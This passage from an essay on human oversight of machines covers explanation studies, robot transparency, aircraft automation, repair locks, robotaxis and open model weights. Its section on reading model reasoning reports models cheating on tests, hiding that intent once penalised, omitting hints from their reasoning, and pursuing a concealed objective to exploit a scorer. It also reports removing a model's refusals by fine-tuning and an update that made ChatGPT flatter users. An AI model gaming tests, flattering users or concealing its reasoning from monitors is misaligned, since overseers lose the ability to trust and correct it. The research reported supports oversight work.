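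Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were chosen to produce bad predictions. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced both far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

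People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following it would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. People without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people who had one.

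A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, produced much the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't seem to explain them.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. This let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction:

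weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw only the eight-feature model's output. But this time, people who could see a formula were no worse at correcting the model on the strange apartments than people who couldn't.

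One possible explanation is anchoring, where a number people have already seen or stated pulls their later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula could correctly guess the inflated prediction, and then had that guess in front of them when they estimated the real price. People who couldn't see the formula guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout, and this misunderstanding may have helped them. Another explanation is that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

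The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who saw the formula were still worse at correcting the errors, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

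The researchers easily found the model's flaw by reading its formula. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and invented an apartment to exploit this. Like the experts who noticed the asthma pattern, they had training and were examining the model itself, while the participants were pricing a series of apartments. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone inspecting it than to someone who uses it all day.

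It isn't always possible to build a simple model. The two-feature and eight-feature models both explained 82% of the variation in apartment prices, so the simpler one lost almost no accuracy. But people already know which quantities are relevant to an apartment's price. A delivery robot's camera image consists of a great many dots of colour, and nobody knows a short formula for detecting a pedestrian from them.

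### Explanations computed after the fact

When a model is too complicated to understand directly, people can use software to try to explain its individual outputs. A common method is feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

The apartment model's attributions are exact. For the last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 350 square feet. By comparison, an ordinary one-bedroom apartment in the same experiment had one bathroom and 788 square feet. The two-feature model adds $1,000 per square foot.

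- Two extra bathrooms: 2 × $350,000 = +$700,000
- 438 fewer square feet: 438 × $1,000 = −$438,000
- Difference in predicted price, before rounding: +$262,000

So the model values an apartment less than half the size at $262,000 more, entirely because of its bathrooms. Ideally, an explanation should let people see, as this breakdown does, that a prediction is wrong and which part of the model is responsible.

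A network has no such list of coefficients, so the software must work out the contributions by experiment. A popular method called LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a review, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, which approximates the model's behaviour near that one input. Another method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, adds the parts of the input in every possible order and averages how much each part changes the output.

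Suppose a classifier rates how positive a two-word review is, and gives these invented scores:

| Words in the review | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

Adding "not" to an empty review changes the score by −0.10, and adding it to "bad" changes it by +0.60, so its average contribution is +0.25. Adding "bad" to an empty review changes the score by −0.40, and adding it to "not" changes it by +0.30, so its average contribution is −0.05. Together, the two contributions equal the 0.20 rise from 0.50 to 0.70.

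The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is misleading because it makes "bad" look almost irrelevant. The word mattered a lot in both cases, but in opposite directions. A single number per word can't show that the meaning depends on how the words combine. The same problem arises with a robot's camera if a shape looks like a pedestrian only because of what is next to it.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

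Many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. People would have done better by always agreeing with it. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that persuades people to agree with it will improve their accuracy, whether or not they understand it any better.

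Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants who judged reviews earned a bonus only if they were right on more than 90%, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

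Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. One of the researchers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, co-invented LIME, so the team was unlikely to be hostile to the method. For the law questions, a researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book or wrote new ones.

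On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they reached 88%. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on this task or the other two.

Although the averages were similar, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer on the beer reviews and law questions did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors there unaided, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

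The explanations may have added so little partly because the confidence figure was already very informative. The AI made eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. A participant who read those 25 carefully and accepted the AI's answer on the rest could have caught all but one of its errors. The highlighted words mostly showed participants why an answer was plausible, which is less useful for deciding when to check it.

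People's opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. For the beer reviews, 53% of participants found explanations useful when a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases, compared with 38% when the software had chosen them, but their decisions were not significantly better. This is another example of perceived control, since people can feel better informed without getting better at correcting the machine.

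A more recent study found a similar pattern with chatbots. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions using a language model's responses. People relied more on a response when it included supporting details for its answer, whether or not it was correct. They relied less on incorrect responses when these included sources or when the supporting details contradicted each other.

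### Unwarranted trust, and the form of explanations

These results support a serious objection to explanations, that they work by persuasion. A fluent reason makes people more trusting, as with Yu and colleagues' sales forecast, but a false answer can come with a reason as fluent as a true one. Bansal and colleagues worry most about cases where a person must make the decision for legal or moral reasons. If an explanation merely persuades a doctor to agree with the computer, the patient loses the doctor's independent judgement. People also tend to follow machines that explain nothing, but an explanation can strengthen that tendency while appearing to correct it.

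The usual reply is that these experiments tested bad explanations. Bansal and colleagues argue that an explanation should let a person see quickly whether the reasoning is sound, but that many methods aim for the most convincing explanation instead. To raise more doubts, they tried highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and adding evidence for the opposite answer when its confidence was low. People did agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but doubt only helps those who can then find the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

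Other changes worked better. The red message about bathrooms helped people correct the apartment model, and sources made people less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. The message points to something odd about the case, and a source lets people check the answer against something outside the model, but neither describes how the model works. So the reply seems right that form matters, but the most useful information may not be an explanation of the model.

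The order of events may also matter. In the experiment where people priced the apartments before hearing about the model, seeing its formula did them no harm. Bansal and colleagues likewise suggest showing the AI's answer only after a person has given her own, or having the AI argue against an answer even when it agrees. But both take time, and people often use these systems to save time. The woman with the pram, for example, would have to wait while an employee wrote down her own guess before looking at the robot's explanation.

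All these participants were laypeople doing short tasks online. A radiologist might use an explanation differently, because she can tell when it is nonsense or because she has less time to read it.

### Robots that display their goals

People facing a robot usually want to know what it is trying to do and don't need a breakdown of its camera image. Bryson and Theodorou describe a way of building robots that makes their goals easy to show. Programmers write separate modules for the robot's skills and a ranked list of its goals, called drives. Each drive has a condition that activates it. While the robot runs, a planner checks hundreds or thousands of times a second which active drive has the highest priority and follows that one. Since the programmers wrote the list, software can display it on a screen and highlight each drive as the robot acts on it.

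In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested such a display with R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. R5 has six drives: sleeping to save its battery, stopping to protect its motors, looking ahead while moving, checking for humans, backing away from obstacles and roaming. It sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it. To an observer who doesn't know this, a robot that drives up to a wall and shuts down probably looks broken.

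In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the display. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why it stopped and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each participant had seen marked the answers out of 6. The average score was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it.

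This is a large effect (Cohen's d of about 0.86), although the experiment was too small to measure it precisely. The researchers repeated the test with 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol, who watched the robot itself, and again found significantly better understanding with the display (p = 0.0013).

The display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's accounts of the robot but hardly changed how many thought they understood its objective. In the online experiment, 68% of those without the display said they understood the objective, compared with 74% of those with it. Some of the inaccurate accounts credited the robot with far more complicated aims and abilities than it had, and people who are confident in such a belief have no reason to look for a display.

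The display did not make the robot seem more intelligent, with average ratings of 2.64 out of 5 without it and 2.74 with it. Bryson and Theodorou later wrote that it did, but the published ratings don't support this. The share of people who said that the robot was "thinking" did increase, from 36% to 65%. This is a little odd, since the display showed them the machine's list of rules, but perhaps people call it thinking when they can see a robot switch between goals.

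Not every robot has room for a screen. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot announce its current behaviour aloud, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display had. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, moved the display to a phone app, which draws the drives next to the robot in the camera picture. In a study with 45 people, those who used the app were more likely to say they would trust such a robot in their home, but the two groups did not differ in whether they would feel safe putting a hand in front of it. The statistics also need some caution, because the paper reports a t value of 0.69 with a p value of 0.01 for how "alive" the robot seemed, and these can't both be right.

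More trust is only an improvement if the robot deserves it, and none of these studies tested whether the display helps people notice that a robot is making a mistake. It might not help with R5, which detects people by their body heat and would also mistake a large dog for a person. The display would then show the drive for detecting humans, which would accurately report the robot's goal but not its error.

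A display may also have effects its designers didn't intend. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) developed a questionnaire on how transparent a robot's behaviour seems and found that people's impressions have three parts: whether they can explain the behaviour, whether they can read it as it happens and whether they can predict it. Changes to the robot's transparency mostly affected whether people felt able to explain its behaviour. Making a robot more predictable also changed the other impressions. The questionnaire measures how well people feel they understand, which in the R5 experiment was nearly unrelated to whether they did.

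The biggest limitation is that someone must have written the goals down. The operator of a delivery robot with a ranked list of drives can see "waiting for the path to clear" on her screen and decide whether to wait too. She couldn't see this if the robot ran on a single network that had learned to turn camera images directly into movements, because there would be no list to display.

### Reading a network's internal workings

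Interpretability research tries to recover such information from networks that nobody designed to be readable. Individual weights have no meaning on their own, so researchers look for patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a place or a grammatical role. They then change a pattern and check whether the output changes as expected, because a pattern can appear whenever a topic comes up without influencing the answer.

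In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step and had not simply memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

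They also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That was not how it had computed the sum, and a user who had only the explanation could not have known this.

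These methods are for specialists. Lindsey and colleagues said that their approach gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. That may be reasonable for investigating one important failure, but an operator supervising six robots can't wait that long.

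Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps people find hidden faults. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who had not been told about this aim then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with it failed.

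But the successful teams also searched the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. It is stronger evidence that secrecy can limit audits, because an outside auditor who can only send questions to a model may miss something that a team with full access finds.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent language models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer because this improves their results on difficult problems. People can also read these steps without needing a specialist to decode them. If an AI agent is about to delete a customer's files because it has misunderstood a request, its written reasoning may show the misunderstanding before it acts. A second model can also read the text and alert a person, which is important when an agent writes far more than anyone has time to check.

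In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitoring model that could read the model's written reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that could see only its actions, because the reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat.

However, the written reasoning may not record what produced the answer, as the example of 36 and 59 suggests. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it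 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had led to it.

The reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. A model can use a small hint without writing anything down, but a long task with many steps may be difficult to complete without writing out some of the plan. Reading the reasoning should therefore work better for catching elaborate misbehaviour than for finding out why a model chose one answer over another. But it can only provide evidence of misbehaviour, not prove that there was none.

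Training can also make the reasoning less informative. When the OpenAI researchers penalised their model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without saying so. Penalising bad intentions that appear in the text therefore makes them harder to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and a large group of researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called the written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity, partly for this reason. Training that rewards only correct final answers might also make the text drift away from ordinary language, and future designs might do more of their reasoning without producing text. The paper recommended that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor and consider the result when deciding how to train and release them.

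In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. People who supervise such a model can still watch its actions, but only once it has started to act.

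## Limited intervention: how designs shut people out

Watching a machine closely is of little use to someone who can't act on what she sees. Four different obstacles can keep a person from intervening, as with a delivery robot that is about to roll over someone's foot:

- no access: the robot has no stop button, or the only button is in an office across town;
- no authority: it has a button, but the button works only for staff;
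- no time: anyone may press the button, but the robot will reach the foot first;
- no effect: she presses the button in time, and the robot keeps rolling.

These obstacles need different remedies, since a longer warning doesn't help someone who has no button to press. Some obstacles can also be justified. Airline passengers have no access to the controls, and few would want other passengers to have it. Whether an obstacle is a good idea depends on who it shuts out, who benefits, and whether anyone else can still intervene.

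### Aircraft that limit their pilots

On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. The computers are designed to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In normal operation, they prevent it from banking more than 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because above a critical angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

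In January 2009 geese disabled both engines of an A320 over New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the plane's stall protection had let him pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall. Sullenberger could not exceed the limit it set, but he had no reason to, since he wanted to avoid a stall.

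The protection depends on accurate measurements. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief, false readings of a very high angle of attack. When a reading jumped, the flight computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), a second false reading at the end of those 1.2 seconds could get through. The computers then responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, and pushed the nose down.

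The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft took a moment to respond. By then, its dive had thrown people without seat belts against the ceiling. That dive and a second, smaller one injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

The Australian investigators knew of no other such case in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and Airbus changed the filter. The protection has probably prevented more accidents than it has caused, although nobody can count how many stalls it has prevented.

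Boeing chose a softer limit for its 777. The aircraft resists pilots who approach the edge of the flight envelope, but they can go beyond it by pulling harder. This protects less against pilots' mistakes than a hard limit does, but it lets them act when the designers have made one. Supporters of this design point to a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew recovered with a pull of about five times the force of gravity, twice what an A320 would allow. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely.

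Even the Airbus limit isn't absolute, because pilots can switch off the units that supply its data. In 2014 a Lufthansa A321 with frozen sensors lost about 4,000 feet while its crew pulled against the protection. The plane was high enough that they had time to exchange messages with engineers on the ground before switching off one of the data units, which disabled the protection.

### Automation that keeps counteracting its operators

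The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were much closer to the ground. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made its nose rise more readily at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail).

MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a single sensor reported a high angle of attack. It moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds, a maximum of 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with a thumb switch and move the stabiliser back. But if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

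A pilot therefore had to undo each push completely. If she used the switch to reverse only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds, the same as after one uncorrected push.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high from the start. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept correcting it. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose dropped further with each round, and the aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

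The pilots had a way to intervene that would have worked. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, turned the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. But the manuals didn't mention MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the automatic system from moving the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, so an action that pilots had good reason to trust no longer stopped the nose-down movement.

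The pilots also had very little time to work this out. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, such as a violently shaking control column. These pilots were paying close attention, unlike a supervisor whose mind has wandered.

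After the Lion Air crash, regulators told pilots to use the cut-out switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. This stopped the motor but left the stabiliser tilted the wrong way. They had to turn it back with a hand wheel, but at their high speed the air pressed on the stabiliser so hard that the first officer couldn't move the wheel. The flight data suggest they switched the motor back on to use the thumb switches. They made two brief corrections, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

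Investigators still disagree about how much the crew could have done. American and French officials objected that the Ethiopian final report (2022) paid too little attention to the pilots' actions. The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, and the wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. The official remedy therefore worked only for a crew who managed their speed correctly while the aircraft kept pitching down.

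Keeping quiet about MCAS helped Boeing sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, but unlike the Airbus limits, it did not benefit the people on board. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary.

Only regulators could still step in, and they grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet within days of the second crash. US regulators let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and can't push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

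### Robots that reject commands

MCAS overpowered its pilots without telling them why. Some researchers have instead built robots that openly decline an order and give a reason. In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described a robot that checks five conditions before it obeys:

- knowledge: does it know how to do what the person asks?
- capacity: is it physically able to do it?
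- priority and timing: can it do it now, given its other tasks?
- social role and obligation: is this someone whose orders it has to follow?
- permissibility: can it do it without breaking a rule, such as one against causing damage?

The robot acts only if the order passes every check. Otherwise it names the check that failed.

In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a table, and a man tells it to walk forward. Its sensors detect no surface beyond the edge, so it declines and says why. The man promises to catch it. The robot takes this into account, concludes that walking is now safe, and steps off the edge into his hands. In another demonstration, a man tells the robot to switch off its obstacle detection, and it replies that he isn't authorised to give that order.

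These refusals create different obstacles. The man by the table has authority, and he can get the robot to comply by supplying a missing fact. The man who wants to switch off the obstacle detection can't argue his way past the check, because he doesn't have the right role. Someone who does could still give the order.

Briggs and Scheutz defend letting robots refuse orders, arguing that a robot that obeys everything is dangerous. Yampolskiy's car, which stops in the middle of a motorway because a passenger said "stop", has this problem. People give bad orders because they are mistaken, because they can't see what the robot can, or because they want to hurt someone. A robot that refuses to walk into a child protects the child and probably also the person who gave the order.

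However, the checks depend on the robot having the right information and rules. The robot on the table believed a promise that it couldn't verify, so someone could have broken it by lying. A robot that wrongly believed a path was blocked would refuse a good order. Someone must also decide what the permissibility check forbids, and the manufacturer might add rules that mainly protect its own interests.

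It also matters which orders a robot may reject. When this robot refuses to walk, it stands still, which is usually safe. A robot that could reject "stop" would be far more worrying, but a designer can exempt that command from the checks. In their video, Złotowski and colleagues described robots as able to disregard human commands but didn't specify which ones, which may be part of why people found the robots threatening. Briggs and Scheutz showed that a system that rejects orders can be built, but their demonstrations didn't test how people react to a robot's refusal.

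### Software that reserves repairs to the maker

A person can own a machine and still be unable to fix it. Modern tractors contain many small computers, called electronic control units, that run functions which used to be mechanical. A farmer can physically replace a failed unit, but the tractor may not work until someone uses special software to pair the new unit with the machine.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and several states sued the tractor maker Deere & Company over this software in January 2025. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleged that only Deere could make a tool capable of every repair, and that the company gave this tool only to its authorised dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a version that lacked key functions. A farmer whose combine stopped mid-harvest might therefore have to wait for a dealer, even if she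 knew what was wrong.

The complaint quotes a Deere employee as saying that most customers would find the weaker tool too expensive, but that if the company offered it, "then we can't be accused of not making it available". If the quotation is fair, the tool mainly gave farmers the appearance of control.

Deere called the lawsuit baseless. CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* reports that the company also argued it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't directly provide them. Deere publicly defended the restrictions on grounds of safety, the environment and intellectual property. The FTC called these arguments a pretext and quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet" against right-to-repair laws.

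Such arguments have some merit. Someone who can freely reprogram an engine can also disable its pollution controls, and electronic locks do deter thieves. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth about $5 million from a Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and that somebody had locked it remotely by the time it reached Chechnya. But a lock against thieves only has to keep out people who don't have the owner's permission, and the farmers owned their machines.

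Deere settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires it to offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers get. These include software for pairing new parts, restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, and resetting electronic locks during a repair. Deere may require an independent mechanic to have the owner's consent, which keeps some protection against theft. It may charge for the tools on "fair and reasonable" terms.

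Deere must provide most of this as soon as the order takes effect, but it has until the end of 2026 to provide the ability to reprogram machines offline. It must also share future tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them. The order lasts 10 years. As the FTC notes, it gains the force of law only when the judge signs it, though Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

Two other disputes are still open. Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to settle a class action by farmers, and according to News From The States, a court will consider on 19 January 2027 whether the settlement is fair. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* mentions separate litigation about Deere's construction and forestry machines, which the FTC's settlement doesn't cover.

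### Driverless taxis and emergency crews

Designs can also shut out people who never chose to use the machine. On 22 January 2023, San Francisco firefighters were working at a fire when a driverless Cruise taxi drove towards their hoses. A hose can burst or lose pressure if a car drives over it. According to a letter from the city's transport agencies to state regulators, the firefighters couldn't stop the car until they smashed its front window.

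They had the best view of the danger and the legal power to direct traffic, but the car had no driver to obey them and no controls they could use. Cruise's remote staff had more control over the car but were not at the fire.

Remote help that works for one car can also fail when many cars need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

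ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that the city's first responders were still complaining in July 2026 that driverless cars were blocking emergency routes and delaying responses. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed fines.

California already had new rules by then. AB 1777, a state law that took effect that month, requires companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency services and fit their cars with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. When an emergency official tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct them away. Police can also send the company a notice of a traffic violation, since there is no driver to ticket. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026 require companies to answer first responders' calls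 within 30 seconds.

A second law, SB 1246, adds penalties for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. According to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, the law also requires local technicians but doesn't take effect until July 2028. Thirty minutes is a long time for someone in an ambulance, so the penalties will do little to prevent shorter delays that are still serious.

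Most of these rules give firefighters a faster way to reach someone who controls the car, but don't let them control it themselves. A technician who can come and move the car would help more when the remote staff are overwhelmed, if she can get through the traffic.

If every taxi had a large stop button, anyone could press it, including a bored teenager or a robber who wants to keep the passenger there. A remote command for clearing taxis from a street carries a similar risk, because the wrong person could learn to send it and use it to block the street instead. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes how attackers who took over many autonomous cars could cause collisions, or disable the cars to create traffic jams and keep emergency services away. The paper mostly concerns future robots with far more capable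 AI, and it gives scenarios without estimating how likely they are.

This is a good reason to check who is giving an order, but not to leave firefighters without any control. For decades, lifts have had a fire service key that lets firefighters take over, while other passengers keep their ordinary buttons. A similar key for taxis could be stolen or copied, so it would be safer if it could only stop a car or move it slowly to the kerb.

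The state can also act against a whole fleet. In November 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). This is a powerful intervention, but it takes a government agency, and it doesn't help when a car is parked across the doors of a fire station.

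### Machines that are too costly to switch off

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX partly because only 387 were in service. Airlines cancelled flights and lost a great deal of money, but most passengers could travel on other aircraft. If nine out of ten airliners had been MAXes, grounding them would have stopped most air travel, and regulators might have hesitated longer even though they had the same power to act.

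Suppose a clinic's scheduling software has a 2% chance of making a serious error this week, which would cost £100,000. The expected loss from leaving it on is 0.02 × £100,000 = £2,000. If the receptionists can go back to a paper diary for £500, the manager should switch the software off until someone has fixed it. Five years later, the clinic has fewer receptionists and nobody knows how to use the diary, so a week without the software costs £20,000. The error is as likely and as harmful as before, but the manager now leaves the software on, even though she has the access, authority and time to switch it off and the switch works.

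A solar storm in May 2024 showed how this can happen on farms. It disrupted the precise satellite positioning that guides many tractors, and the technology site 404 Media reported that some American farmers stopped planting at the busiest time of year. Most could still have steered by hand, but their machines rely on recorded positions to follow the same rows later in the season, so crooked or misplaced rows might have caused trouble for months. These farmers lost the guidance for only a day or two, but a farmer who switched it off because she distrusted it would face the same problems for as long as she kept it off.

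The philosopher David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an extreme version of this, in which firms automate one sensible task after another.

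Dependence, unlike a repair lock, can arise without anyone designing it. The people who depend on a machine often benefit from it, and a clinic that saves money every week for five years may have made a good bargain even if it can no longer switch the machine off. It can keep some control by paying for a fallback, such as a few staff who still practise using the diary. People tend to give this up because it looks like a waste of money in a good year.

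### Model weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and began to reverse it within days. OpenAI could do this because users only sent messages to the model and never had a copy.

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on people's own computers.

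Meta deliberately published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. It had trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can train it further. In *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) removed most of these refusals from one version for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a published model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

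Making a model's weights openly available shuts out its maker and gives users control. They can study the model's internal workings, adapt it to their own purposes and keep using it after its developer loses interest or goes bankrupt. No company can do to them what Deere allegedly did to farmers. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that openly available weights increase the risk that terrorists will use AI to build weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The people harmed by such an attack would have no say in how anyone uses the model.

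Other people can still limit some of the harm, but they have to find the copy first. A website can stop hosting the weights, a cloud company can close the account of a customer who misuses them, and the police can seize a computer.

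## Machines that can be stopped, overridden and corrected

Engineers worked out how to stop machines safely long before people worried about stopping AI, and factory robots now have some of the most detailed rules. The main international standard for them is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition of its second part, published in February 2025, lists three kinds of stop (ISO, 2025). A normal stop ends ordinary work. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when someone steps through a light curtain, a set of light beams across the entrance to the robot's area.

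A separate electrical standard describes what happens to the motors:

- category 0: cut the power at once;
- category 1: brake under power, then cut the power;
- category 2: brake under power and leave the power on.

An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so it can't use category 2.

Engineers treat the red emergency stop button, a robot's best-known safety device, as a supplement to other protection. An arm that moves at one metre per second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second, before they could press the button. The button is more useful for problems that no sensor is set up to detect, such as smoke. After an emergency stop, the robot must stay still until someone resets it, so that it doesn't start again while a person is leaning over it. When a person entering the area triggers a protective stop instead, some robots resume by themselves once the person has left.

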